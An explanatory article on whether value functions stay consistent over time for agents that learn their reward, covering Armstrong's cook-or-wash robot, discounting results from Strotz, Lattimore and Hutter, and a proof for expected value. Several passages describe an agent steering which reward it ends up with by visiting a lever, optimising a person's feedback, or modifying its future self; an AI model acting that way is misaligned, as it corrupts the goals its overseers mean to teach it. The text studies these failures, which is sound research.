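# Consistent and inconsistent value functions for agents that learn their reward

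## Agents that do not yet know their reward function

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents act, observe what follows, and receive a numerical reward. In the standard case, the reward function, the rule that turns what happened into a number, is already fixed, and the agent only has to find the behaviour that earns the most reward. An agent that learns its reward has several candidate reward functions and must find out which one is right while it is already acting. In the meantime, it needs a value function, a rule for scoring its plans. There is more than one reasonable-looking way to define a value function, and under some of them the agent settles on a plan that it will abandon halfway through.

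Designers leave the reward function open mostly because good ones are hard to write. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) compares the job to designing the scoring rules of a game. A programmer usually begins with a proxy, a simple reward function that seems roughly right. The agent then finds an easy, unintended way to score well on the proxy, the programmer adds a requirement, and the cycle repeats. Having the agent learn the reward function from people is an attempt to escape this cycle, since people can correct the agent's estimate as the exploits come to light. Usually the learning happens first and the optimising afterwards. The paper studies a single agent that does both at once, in one continuous run, so its estimate of the reward can change while it is carrying out a plan.

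### Histories, policies and rewards

At each step the agent takes an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$. A history is the record of both so far:

$$h_n = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_n o_n$$

A history $h_i$ has $i$ steps, where $i$ is at most $m$, the number of steps in an episode. So $h_m$ is a complete history, and $h_0$ is the empty history the agent starts with. When a longer history is under discussion, $h_i$ is its first $i$ steps.

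A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action after every history, or a probability for each action. The environment, $\mu$, does the matching job on the other side: it gives the probability of each observation, given the history so far and the action just taken. Multiply the two together, step by step, and the result is the probability of a whole history:

$$P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid h_{i-1}, \pi)\, P(o_i \mid h_{i-1} a_i, \mu)$$

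If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, every factor is 0 or 1 and exactly one complete history is possible. If the only randomness is a fair coin that the agent flips at the first step, two histories are possible, each with probability 1/2.

Many environments have a simpler underlying structure, in which the next state of the world depends only on the present state and action. Such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) if the agent sees the state, and a partially observable MDP (POMDP) if the agent sees only an observation produced by the state.

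A reward function $R$ gives a number to each history. The number for $h_i$ is the reward that arrives at step $i$, and the total reward of an episode is the sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} R(h_i) = R(h_1) + R(h_2) + \dots + R(h_m)$$

Rewards depend on histories here, although states would be simpler, because a state can leave out what the agent did. For example, a reward for cleaning a floor has to differ between a floor the agent cleaned and one that was never dirty, but a snapshot of the clean floor could be the same in both cases.

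### Several candidates and a rule for weighing them

An agent that is uncertain about its reward has a set of candidate reward functions instead of one. Its beliefs about them can only come from its history, because the history contains everything it has done and seen. A learning process, $\rho$, is a rule that assigns to each history $h$ and each candidate $R$ a probability $\rho(R \mid h)$ that $R$ is the right one. For any one history, these probabilities add up to 1.

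This definition is deliberately very broad. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* (Armstrong, 2017) lists some of the procedures that fit it: a person and a machine working together on a task, a question-and-answer session, and plain observation of human behavior. Each gives the agent a probability for every candidate after $m$ turns. The definition does not require those probabilities to be accurate, so a rule that assigns equal probability to every candidate after every history also counts as a learning process.

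Armstrong distinguishes the conclusion about the reward function that a learning process reaches from a complete history from the agent's running estimate of that conclusion, based on a partial history. Every learning process must provide the final conclusion, but only some also provide a running estimate. When both exist, they must agree once the episode is over. The robot described below has both.

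In another version, $\rho$ takes the agent's policy as an input alongside its history. Suppose that going east makes a certain reward function the right one. An agent that has firmly decided to go east could then argue, by ordinary probabilistic reasoning, that this reward function is the right one even before it moves. Armstrong allowed for this in *Reward function learning*, a pair of posts from April 2018, though the rule he gave his own robot uses only the history.

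### From Dewey's value learner to the present formalism

The idea of an agent with a pool of possible goals goes back to Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey was considering machines far more intelligent than people, and he objected that a reinforcement learner's goal is to maximise its expected reward, a goal people don't share. He proposed an agent he called a value learner. Its designers specify what counts as evidence about its goal, rather than the goal itself, and the agent works out the goal from that evidence.

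Dewey's agent deals in utility functions. A utility function $U$ gives one number to an entire history, where a reward function pays out step by step; the total reward of an episode is one example of a utility function. The value learner has a probability for each candidate $U$ given a history, and it scores a complete history by the average

$$\sum_{U} P(U \mid h_m)\, U(h_m)$$

To choose an action, the agent considers every complete history that could follow, multiplies each history's score by the probability that the action leads to it, and picks the action with the highest sum. *Value learners & wireheading*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a drone that is bringing someone a sandwich and can fly to either their workplace or their home. The drone has two candidate utility functions. One is worth 1 if the sandwich reaches the office, the other is worth 1 if it reaches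 the house, and each is worth 0 otherwise. If a history includes a message sent by the customer from work, and that message puts the probability of the office function at 0.9, then the history scores 0.9 if it ends with a delivery to the office and 0.1 if it ends with a delivery to the house.

Dewey's sum uses the probabilities the agent would have at the end of the history, not the ones it has when it chooses. So a message the customer has not yet sent already counts in the score of any future that contains it.

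LessWrong's reference entry on *value learning* compares the design to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions over whole histories. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, which raises the question of what it means when the predictions stop. One interpretation is that the agent may die at that point. This question doesn't arise when the number of steps is fixed and the environment always yields a next observation.

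Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built on Dewey's work. His first concern was that learning a value differs from learning a fact. An agent seldom gains from a false belief about the weather, but it may well gain, judged by its current values, from learning one set of values rather than another. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) named this problem and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Two years later, he, Jan Leike and Laurent Orseau restated the problem in terms of reinforcement learning, using a POMDP without a reward function, a finite set of candidate reward functions, and a learning process that chooses among them. When a commenter asked how this differed from an earlier formalism, Armstrong replied that it added nothing, that all these formalisms were much alike, and that he had picked this one to suit the intended audience.

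He was right about the substance, but the versions differ in what a reward function takes as input. In the 2017 version, it takes a single observation. In the 2018 version, it takes a history and returns a number between −1 and 1. In the 2020 version, by Armstrong and colleagues, it takes a complete history and returns one number for all of it, which makes it the same as Dewey's utility function. They note in a footnote that their results also hold for rewards given at each step. The 2018 version is the most useful for studying consistency over time, because an agent can ignore past rewards, or judge an early reward by its later beliefs, only when rewards arrive one at a time.

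### The robot that can cook or wash

Armstrong's example in *Reward function learning* is a household robot that is better off specialising in one chore. Its owner has switched it on, and it doesn't yet know whether its job is cooking or washing. It lives on six squares:

| | Top room: two uncooked pizzas | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| **West square:** sets the reward to $R_w$ | **Centre:** start | **Near east square:** empty | **Far east square:** sets the reward to $R_c$ |
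| | **Bottom room:** one mud splatter | | |

The robot can move north, south, east or west (N, S, E, W). When it enters the top room, it cooks both pizzas at once, and when it enters the bottom room, it washes off the mud. If it walks into a wall, it turns off and the episode ends, and any remaining steps give zero reward. The environment is deterministic and fully observable.

There are two candidate reward functions. The cooking reward, $R_c$, gives 1/2 for each of the two pizzas and nothing for the mud splatter. The washing reward, $R_w$, gives 1/2 for the mud splatter and nothing for pizza. Both subtract 1/20 for each turn on which the robot is still active, to discourage delay. There is no penalty for the turn on which the robot hits a wall, because the episode is over by the end of that turn.

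Suppose first that the robot knows its reward function. Under $R_c$ it should go north, cook, and walk into a wall, for a total of $1 - 1/20 = 0.95$. Under $R_w$ it should go south, wash, and walk into a wall, for a total of $1/2 - 1/20 = 0.45$. The table compares these two plans with a third, in which the robot does both chores.

| Plan | Total under $R_c$ | Total under $R_w$ |
|---|---|---|
| N, N: cook, then stop | 0.95 | −0.05 |
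| S, S: wash, then stop | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| N, S, S, S: cook, wash, then stop | 0.85 | 0.35 |

Doing the second chore takes two more active turns and reduces the reward by 0.1, whichever reward function is the right one. A robot that knows its job therefore does only that job. It has to be active for at least one turn, because the centre has a square on every side and the robot must enter one of them before it can walk into a wall.

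The robot now starts without knowing whether $R_w$ or $R_c$ is the correct reward function. There are levers in the west square and the far east square, and the robot's learning process depends on which of these squares it visited most recently. The process assigns probability 1 to $R_w$ if that was the west square and to $R_c$ if it was the far east square. Until the robot has visited one of them, each reward function has probability 1/2. The levers give no reward, and moving to reach them reduces the robot's reward by 1/20 a turn, like any other movement.

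A robot that goes E, E gives $R_c$ and $R_w$ even odds after the first move and is certain of $R_c$ after the second. If it then goes W, W, W, it is still certain of $R_c as it passes back through the centre, but is certain of $R_w$ when it reaches the west square. The five moves incur a total penalty of 1/4, and the robot has done no work.

The example also shows why a learning process has to take histories as input. Armstrong counts 36 states while the robot is active (six positions, times zero, one or two uncooked pizzas, times mud or no mud), plus one for the end of the episode. None of these states includes any information about the levers. A robot that has gone E, E, W, W and a robot that has gone W, E are therefore in the same state, in the centre with two uncooked pizzas and mud to wash, even though one has the job of cooking and the other has the job of washing.

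### A list to read and a list to write on

It is odd to say that this robot learns anything by going east, because going there makes cooking its job. Before it moves, there is no fact about its job to discover there.

The second of the two posts describes a variant without the levers. The owner is in the far east square and already wants either cooking or washing, which the robot initially considers equally likely. When the robot enters that square, the owner tells it which. The robot again goes E, E and again becomes certain of its reward function. But the answer is $R_c$ half the time and $R_w$ half the time, and it was fixed before the robot set out.

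The robot can find out what its owner wishes, but finding out doesn't change the wish. With the levers, the robot can also change the answer itself. The robot may find it hard to tell the two cases apart, because $\rho$ has the same form in both and maps a history to probabilities.

In practice, a list that is safe at first may not stay safe. A stronger agent may be able to edit a record that a weak agent can only read. People are also an uncertain case, since their answers can depend on how the agent asks the question. Armstrong and colleagues point out that an agent which learns from a person while it optimises can optimise that person's feedback too. The robot with the levers doesn't need such sophisticated methods, because the lever that makes cooking its job is two squares away and cooking gives twice the reward of washing.

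## What it means for a value function to be consistent over time

Whether the trip to the cooking lever is worth making depends on how the robot scores its plans, and it can score them again after every move. If the new scores favour another plan, the robot will drop its current one. A value function is consistent over time if a plan that is best under it now is still best under it at every later history the plan can lead to, so the robot never has to switch plans.

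To state this exactly, let $W(\pi \mid h_n)$ be the score that a value function $W$ gives to the policy $\pi$ from the standpoint of the history $h_n$. Let $P(h_k \mid h_n, \pi, \mu)$ be the probability that an agent at $h_n$ that follows $\pi$ will reach the longer history $h_k$. Suppose $\pi$ is a best policy at $h_n$:

$$W(\pi \mid h_n) \ge W(\pi' \mid h_n) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'$$

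Then $W$ is consistent over time if $\pi$ is also a best policy at every history it can reach from there:

$$W(\pi \mid h_k) \ge W(\pi' \mid h_k) \quad \text{for every } \pi' \text{ and every } h_k \text{ with } P(h_k \mid h_n, \pi, \mu) > 0$$

Ties don't violate consistency, since $\pi$ only has to be among the best. Histories that $\pi$ cannot reach don't matter either. A plan to go north can include absurd instructions for what to do after going south, because the robot will never need them. The condition must hold in every environment, so a value function is inconsistent if the agent abandons its best plan in even one.

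Armstrong's *Reward function learning* explains informally that an agent that tries to maximise an inconsistent value function will wish that its future self did not maximise it. Suppose that $\pi$ is the best policy at the start, but another policy scores higher at some later history $h_k$. The agent will switch when it reaches $h_k$. But "follow $\pi$, then switch at $h_k$" is also a policy the agent could have chosen at the start, when it scored no higher than $\pi$. So, as valued at the start, the switch gains nothing and usually loses something.

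An agent that foresees the switch therefore has a reason to interfere with its later self. *Value learners & wireheading* describes an agent that looks only $N$ steps ahead. It will want to modify itself to look $N-1$ steps ahead at the next step, then $N-2$, and so on, because otherwise its later self will care about steps that it doesn't care about now.

An agent can act differently after new information and still be consistent. In the variant without levers, the robot can plan to visit its owner and then do whichever chore the owner names. It follows that plan whether it ends up cooking or washing. It is inconsistent only if, after hearing that its job is, say, washing, it no longer wants to follow the plan.

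We also cannot find an inconsistency by examining the agent's preferences at a single moment. An agent that ranks plans by a number always has transitive preferences, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) assumes that preferences are complete and transitive at every date, yet the preferences at two dates can still disagree.

### Strotz's question

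In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) imagined a person who plans how to consume a fixed stock of goods over time, with no risk involved. He asked whether the person, if free to reconsider, would keep to the plan when everything turned out as expected. He concluded that in general they would not.

Inconsistency over time comes from discounting, which means weighting rewards by when they arrive, usually with less weight on later ones. Strotz pointed out that the weight of a future pleasure can depend on its date or on its distance from the present. His example was a glass of champagne next September 26. He might value it highly because that day is his birthday, a reason that stays the same as the day approaches. Or he might give it little weight because the day is far off, a reason that weakens as the day approaches. When weights depend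 on distance, a person who reconsiders the plan next month will use different weights.

Strotz found one exception, exponential (or geometric) discounting, which he called the harmony case. Under this discounting, a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$, for a fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward always has 0.9 times the weight of an equal reward one step earlier, however far away both are. In Strotz's terms, 1957 and 1958 have the same relative importance in 1956 as in 1957, so someone who divides their consumption between those two years in 1956 will confirm the division a year later.

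Hyperbolic discounting, which many psychologists and economists consider a better description of people, lacks this property. Its simplest form gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+t)$. Delaying an immediate reward by one step halves its weight, but delaying a reward nine steps away by one more step reduces its weight by only about 9%. This fits the well-known experimental finding that many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have the \$100 immediately.

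A person can have the same preferences every day and still be inconsistent over time. For example, someone may decide each morning to start saving tomorrow, and so never save. Halevy distinguishes three properties of preferences, using choices between dated payments. Preferences at one date are stationary if delaying both payments by the same amount never changes which one the person prefers. Preferences are time invariant if the person ranks payments the same way at every date, with delays counted from the present. They are time consistent if the person, at different dates, ranks the same two payments on the same two calendar days in the same way. The person who puts off saving has preferences that are time invariant but not time consistent. Any two of the properties imply the third, but no single one implies another.

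Halevy also tested the difference between stationarity and time consistency on first-year students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between a payment and another a week later, then chose again when the earlier date arrived. More than half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students also had stationary preferences, so their reversals must have come from preferences that changed between the two sessions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example of someone whose preferences about wine are not stationary, although they and their future self agree on whether to have wine on day 10.

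### Weights that change with age

Strotz's person has one discount function for life, and it simply moves forward with the present. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, allow the agent a different discount function at each age. Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that the agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

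$$\sum_{t \ge k} d_t^k\, r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. They prove that the agent is consistent in every environment exactly when, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

At every age, in other words, the weights on the remaining steps are the original weights, all multiplied by the same number.

This condition is sufficient because multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every plan's score by that number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. To prove that it is necessary, Lattimore and Hutter let the agent choose between a reward at one step and another at a later step, with the sizes set so that the agent at step 1 is indifferent. If the ratio between the two weights has changed by step $k$, the agent at step $k$ prefers one of the rewards, and a slight change in the size of either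 can make the agent at step 1 prefer the other. Strotz's result follows as a special case. If the weights depend only on distance in time, the condition makes each weight a fixed multiple of the one before, which is geometric discounting.

Consistency does not require geometric discounting if the weight on a given delay can change with the agent's age. The initial weights can follow any pattern, as long as each time step keeps its weight as the agent ages. For instance, an agent with a fixed lifetime gives weight 1 to every step up to its last and 0 to every later step. It is consistent because it gives each step the same weight at every age. An undiscounted episode of $m$ steps works this way.

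An agent that always looks two steps ahead also uses only the weights 1 and 0, but the steps it counts change as time passes, so it can put off a reward for ever. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the agent can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. The agent counts only the present step and the next. At step 1 it waits, since 2/3 is more than 1/2. At step 2 it waits again, since 3/4 is more than 2/3. The same happens at every later step, so it never collects a reward. For a geometric agent with $\gamma = 0.9$, collecting at once is worth 0.5, and waiting one, two or three steps is worth 0.6, 0.6075 or 0.583. It therefore waits two steps and collects 3/4, and it has no reason to change its plan on the way.

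Most inconsistent agents will lose much less than this. Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on how much the agent at step 1 can lose, by its own standard, because its preferences later change. The limit gets smaller as the weights the agent uses at different ages get closer together, so rounding errors in a geometric discount function do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter also note that game-playing programs commonly search to a fixed depth and that this seldom hurts their play, presumably because few strategic games reward endless delay.

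### Three ways to handle a change of mind

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study how much an observer can infer about an agent's reward function from its behaviour. They need to know how an agent behaves when its preferences will reverse, and they illustrate this with a gym membership.

The agent can buy a membership, with reward −1, or go home, with reward 0. If it buys, it can then exercise, with reward −16, or go home. If it exercises, it enjoys the benefits one step later, with reward 30. It discounts hyperbolically, with weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for the present step and the next two. Before it buys, its three options are worth:

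- go home: 0
- buy, then go home: −1 + 0 = −1
- buy, exercise, enjoy: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

So the best plan is to buy the membership and then exercise. Once the agent has bought it, exercising is one step closer, and the sum becomes −16 + 30/2 = −1. Going home is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers to go home, even though it has learned nothing new.

How an agent with an inconsistent value function acts depends on how it deals with its later change of mind. A naive agent ignores the change. At each step it works out the best plan from there and takes the first action, as if it were going to carry out the rest. A sophisticated agent predicts the change and chooses the best action given what it will actually do later. A resolute agent carries out its first plan regardless.

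| Agent | Behaviour | Total, by the agent's initial standard |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | buys, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | goes home at once | 0 |
| Resolute | buys, exercises, enjoys | 1 |

Under exponential discounting, all three would do the same, as Skalse and Abate prove for every environment of this type. The gym shows why. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, buying and exercising is worth

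$$-1 + \gamma\,(-16 + 30\gamma)$$

before the purchase, and the part in brackets is exactly what exercising is worth after it. If the whole sum is positive, then the bracket must be positive too, and an agent that wanted to buy and exercise will still want to exercise.

Reinforcement learning algorithms make heavy use of the Bellman equation, in which the value now equals the reward plus $\gamma$ times the value at the next step. An algorithm can learn to estimate values by correcting its present estimate towards the reward it receives plus $\gamma$ times its next estimate. Researchers sometimes call an estimate consistent when the two sides match, but this is different from consistency over time. A half-trained program's estimates can violate this equation even if the value function it is trying to estimate would never make it abandon a plan. The two senses are still connected, since Skalse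 and Abate point out that, without exponential discounting, naive and sophisticated agents generally have no such equation.

Being resolute looks best in the table, but only by the standard the agent had at the start. After the purchase, the resolute agent does something it now considers worse than going home. Strotz thought that people seldom manage this by willpower and need to restrict their future choices in advance, which he called precommitment. He took his annual salary in twelve monthly parts instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. When precommitment wasn't possible, he recommended choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow, as the sophisticated agent does.

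Sophistication may not determine what the agent should do. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's successive selves as players in a game, each choosing one action, and look for a policy from which no single player would want to depart. The two-step agent that waits for ever has two such policies. It can collect at every odd step, which brings in 1/2, or at every even step, which brings in 2/3. Here the first self can pick the better policy, but there isn't always an obvious way to choose, and Lattimore and Hutter consider this another reason to use consistent weights.

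### Two candidates with different discount rates

So far, each agent has had one reward function and an awkward way of discounting it. An agent that is uncertain between two reward functions can be inconsistent even if it would be consistent with either one alone.

Suppose a short-term candidate discounts by 0.5 a step and a long-term candidate discounts by 0.9 a step. Each has probability 1/2, whatever the agent observes. Each turn, the agent restarts discounting from the current step, so the present always has weight 1. At some point it will have to choose between an immediate reward of 10, which counts only under the short-term candidate, and a reward of 6 one step later, which counts only under the long-term candidate. The table omits the probability of 1/2 because it halves both sides of the comparison.

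| Steps until the choice | Short-term 10 | Long-term 6, one step later |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 3.19 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 4.37 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.86 |
| 0 | 10.00 | 5.40 |

From five steps away, the agent plans to wait for the long-term reward, which seems ten times better. It keeps this plan until one step before the choice, when its preference reverses. Both candidates discount exponentially, and the agent has learned nothing about which is right. Its preference reverses only because it averages two different discount rates and measures delays from the current step.

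*Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (Armstrong, 2017) uses the same structure to represent a person with long-term aims and short-term temptations. Armstrong noted that with a single discount rate, restarting the clock would only rescale the reward, which changes no decision. One way to restore consistency is to keep the clock running from the first step. When the agent above reaches the choice five steps later, the short-term candidate has weight 0.03 and the long-term one 0.59, so the agent still compares 0.31 with 3.19, as it did when it made the plan. In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy called this the correct answer by definition, because an agent designing its own successor would make it follow the agent's current reward function. Armstrong objected that the short-term reward soon counts for almost nothing. His alternative was to give both rewards the same rate, but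 this makes the short-term reward far more important in long-term plans than it was before.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, consider groups whose members discount at different rates, such as a family that shares its savings. They prove that a weighted sum of the members' preferences is consistent only if each member's weight shrinks at that member's own discount rate, counted from a fixed starting date. If the group keeps the weights constant instead, it will reverse its plans.

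This result is awkward for an agent that is learning its reward, because its weights are supposed to be probabilities. In the example, the shrunken weights start out equal and are about 5 to 95 after five steps. The agent would have to act as if it were now nearly certain of the long-term candidate, without any evidence for it.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, generalises the problem to any agent that combines several objectives. His example is an agent that can work or play each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work gives 0.3 and has a factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two values:

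| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| play every day | 1.00 |
| work every day | 3.00 |
| play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one day and then work, so the agent plays. The next day it faces the same table, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan of the four.

Pitis proves that no other formula of the same kind would help. He requires the combined preferences to satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, to be consistent over time, and to be indifferent between two options whenever all the objectives are. He also requires that every objective can affect the result, and that the method works whatever the objectives are. If rewards depend only on the present state and action, no method can meet all these conditions when the objectives' discount rates differ, because the combination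 would need to have the same discount rate as each objective.

The solution is to let the weights of the objectives depend on the history, with each weight shrinking at its own rate, as in Millner and Heal's result. The agent must then store one extra number per objective. After the first day, play has weight 0.5 and work has weight 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing one more day and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work as planned.

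But Pitis does not think an agent should always be consistent. Under this rule, the first day's preferences override all later ones, even if the agent or the people it works for have since changed their minds. He proposes a compromise, historical discounting, in which the first day's preferences gradually lose influence. He tries it on an agent that gradually comes to value an occasional day of play. With a fading factor of 0.9, the agent plays once, works for 14 days, and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this is worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 for playing once and then working forever.

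## Why the standard expected value is consistent

The usual way to score a plan under uncertainty is by its expected value, which is the average score of the ways the episode may end, weighted by their probabilities. Such a value function is consistent over time in every environment, for almost any choice of scores.

Let $U(h_m)$ be the score of the complete history $h_m$. The expected value of the policy $\pi$ at the history $h_n$ is

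$$V(\pi \mid h_n) = \sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid h_n, \pi)\, U(h_m)$$

The environment $\mu$ is fixed, so the formulas omit it. Complete histories that do not begin with $h_n$ have probability 0, so only continuations of $h_n$ contribute to the sum.

### The proof

To get from $h_n$ to the ending $h_m$, the agent must first reach the history one step longer, $h_{n+1}$, and then go on from there. The probability of the whole journey is the product of the two parts:

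$$P(h_m \mid h_n, \pi) = P(h_{n+1} \mid h_n, \pi)\, P(h_m \mid h_{n+1}, \pi)$$

Now put this product into the definition of $V$ and group the endings by their next step:

$$V(\pi \mid h_n) = \sum_{h_{n+1}} P(h_{n+1} \mid h_n, \pi) \sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid h_{n+1}, \pi)\, U(h_m)$$

The inner sum is the definition of $V(\pi \mid h_{n+1})$, which gives

$$V(\pi \mid h_n) = \sum_{h_{n+1}} P(h_{n+1} \mid h_n, \pi)\, V(\pi \mid h_{n+1})$$

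The value of a plan today is the average of its possible values tomorrow. This is a case of the law of total expectation: an overall average equals the average of the group averages, with each group weighted by its probability. Repeating the step gives the same equation for any later time $k$.

Suppose now that $\pi$ is a best policy at $h_n$, but that at some later history $h_k$, which $\pi$ can reach, another policy $\pi'$ scores higher. Build a third policy, $\sigma$, which copies $\pi'$ at $h_k$ and everything that follows it, and copies $\pi$ everywhere else. Since $\sigma$ and $\pi$ act alike until $h_k$, they reach it with the same probability. They also act alike on every branch that misses $h_k$, so those branches contribute the same to both scores. The only difference is at $h_k$:

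$$V(\sigma \mid h_n) - V(\pi \mid h_n) = P(h_k \mid h_n, \pi)\,\big[\,V(\pi' \mid h_k) - V(\pi \mid h_k)\,\big]$$

Both factors on the right are positive, so $\sigma$ is better than $\pi$ at $h_n$. This contradicts the assumption that $\pi$ is a best policy there, so no such $\pi'$ can exist, and $V$ is consistent.

A two-step tree illustrates this with numbers. A household robot reads a note from its owner, which names cooking or washing with equal probability, and then does one of the two chores. Cooking scores 1 after a cooking note, washing scores 1/2 after a washing note, and the wrong chore scores 0.

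| Plan | After a cooking note | After a washing note | Value before reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| always wash | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| always cook | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| do the chore in the note | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A robot that plans always to cook will want to switch to washing if it finds a washing note, because washing is then better by 0.5. The chance of a washing note is 1/2, so planning that switch in advance raises the plan's expected value by 0.25, from 0.50 to 0.75. The plan to do whichever chore the note names cannot be improved after either note, so the robot will keep to it.

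### Bellman's equation over histories

The agent can find a best plan by working backwards. Let $V^*(h_n)$ be the highest value that any policy has at $h_n$. At the end of an episode it is simply $U(h_m)$. Before that,

$$V^*(h_n) = \max_a \sum_o P(o \mid h_n a)\, V^*(h_n a o)$$

This is Bellman's equation with histories in place of states. An agent that recomputes the values at every step gets the same ones each time. If several actions tie for best, the agent may choose a different one when it recomputes, but all of them lead to the same $V^*$. Lattimore and Hutter point out that if an agent's discount weights are inconsistent, how it breaks a tie can change the total it ends up with.

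The more familiar version of the equation, with the reward now plus the discounted value of the next step, leaves out past rewards. If the agent knows its reward function, this makes no difference, because what it has already earned is the same under every plan it can still follow. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives this version for agents that work with whole histories, with any sequence of fixed weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ that has a finite sum. Let $\Gamma_t$ be the sum of the weights from step $t$ onwards. The value of an action at step $t$ is then the average, over what the agent may observe next, of

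$$\frac{\gamma_t r_t + \Gamma_{t+1} V(h_t)}{\Gamma_t}$$

where $h_t$ is the history after that observation. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ makes the remaining weights add up to 1 at every step and leaves the ranking of the plans unchanged.

### What the proof assumes

The inner sum in the proof is the agent's later value only if the agent still uses the same $U$ later. An agent that restarts its discounting from the present has a new $U$ at every step, so an improvement it finds at $h_k$ may not be an improvement under the $U$ it used at $h_n$. However, at $h_k$ the agent can multiply $U$ by any positive number, or add any amount already determined by $h_k$, because neither changes how it ranks the remaining plans.

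The proof also relies on $V$ being an average, which means that a better continuation on one branch raises the total by the gain times that branch's probability, whatever happens on the other branches. Other summaries lack this property. The worst case, for example, may not change when one branch improves.

The argument also requires that $U$ depend only on the history, not on the policy that produced it. Otherwise, replacing $\pi$ by $\sigma$ could change the scores of branches on which the two policies act alike. Similarly, the environment's observations can depend on what the agent has done, but not on what it would have done in some other situation. If another party could read the agent's whole policy and respond to it, changing the policy on one branch could affect what happens on all of them.

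Finally, the agent must update its beliefs by conditioning, also called Bayesian updating. When it reaches $h_{n+1}$, it discards the endings that are no longer possible and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor so that they add up to 1. This lets us write the probability of an ending as a product in the proof.

The agent does not need to know its environment. Armstrong and colleagues give it a prior $\xi$, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in. After a history $h$, the probability of the environment $\mu$ is

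$$P(\mu \mid h, \xi) = \frac{P(h \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid \xi)}{P(h \mid \xi)}$$

Averaging the predictions of all the environments with these weights gives a probability for the next observation, so $\xi$ behaves like a single environment. The proof therefore works with $\xi$ in place of $\mu$, even if the prior is inaccurate. An agent with false beliefs may choose a terrible plan, but it will not abandon that plan at any history to which it gave a positive probability. If something happens that the agent considered impossible, conditioning on it would require dividing by zero, so the proof does not cover what the agent does next.

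### Agents that do not condition

Suppose the robot's note is right about the owner's wish only 60% of the time, and the score depends on the wish itself, which the owner reveals after the chore. After a washing note, cooking is worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 and washing is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Cooking regardless of the note is therefore the best plan, and it is worth 0.50.

Now suppose the robot overreacts to notes, so that a washing note makes it 80% sure that the owner wants washing. After reading one, it values cooking at 0.20 and washing at 0.40, so it washes. By its beliefs before it read the note, this behaviour is worth only 0.45. The loss of 0.05 is the 1/2 chance of a washing note times 0.10, the amount by which cooking was actually better.

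*Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian* (Epstein and Le Breton, 1993) showed that consistency can force an agent to update by conditioning. Epstein and Le Breton assumed Leonard Savage's axioms, a standard foundation for choice under uncertainty, except for the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two plans have the same results whenever an event fails to happen, the choice between them should depend only on their results when it does happen. Expected value always satisfies the principle, so leaving it out allows for agents that do not maximise an average. Epstein and Le Breton found that if such an agent satisfies Savage's other axioms and is consistent over time, it must update by Bayes' rule.

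One reply is to accept the inconsistency. *Non-Bayesian updating*, by Epstein, Noor and Sandroni, models an agent that gives too much weight either to its prior beliefs or to new data, knows this, and plans accordingly. It resembles the sophisticated agent that decided against the gym membership. If the robot had the same self-knowledge, it would prefer not to read the note. Cooking without reading it is worth 0.50, and reading it leads to behaviour worth 0.45, so the robot would give up as much as 0.05 in value to avoid free information. A robot that conditions never needs to avoid the note, because it can read it and cook anyway.

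Another reply is to drop the assumption that the agent can rank any two plans. In a model due to Truman Bewley, the agent has several priors and prefers one plan to another only if the first is better under all of them. When the priors disagree, it has no preference. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) describes a kind of folk theorem, discussed by Bewley and by Epstein and Le Breton, that consistency in this model is equivalent to updating each prior separately by Bayes' rule. A consistent agent therefore still conditions on what it learns, even though it has no single prior.

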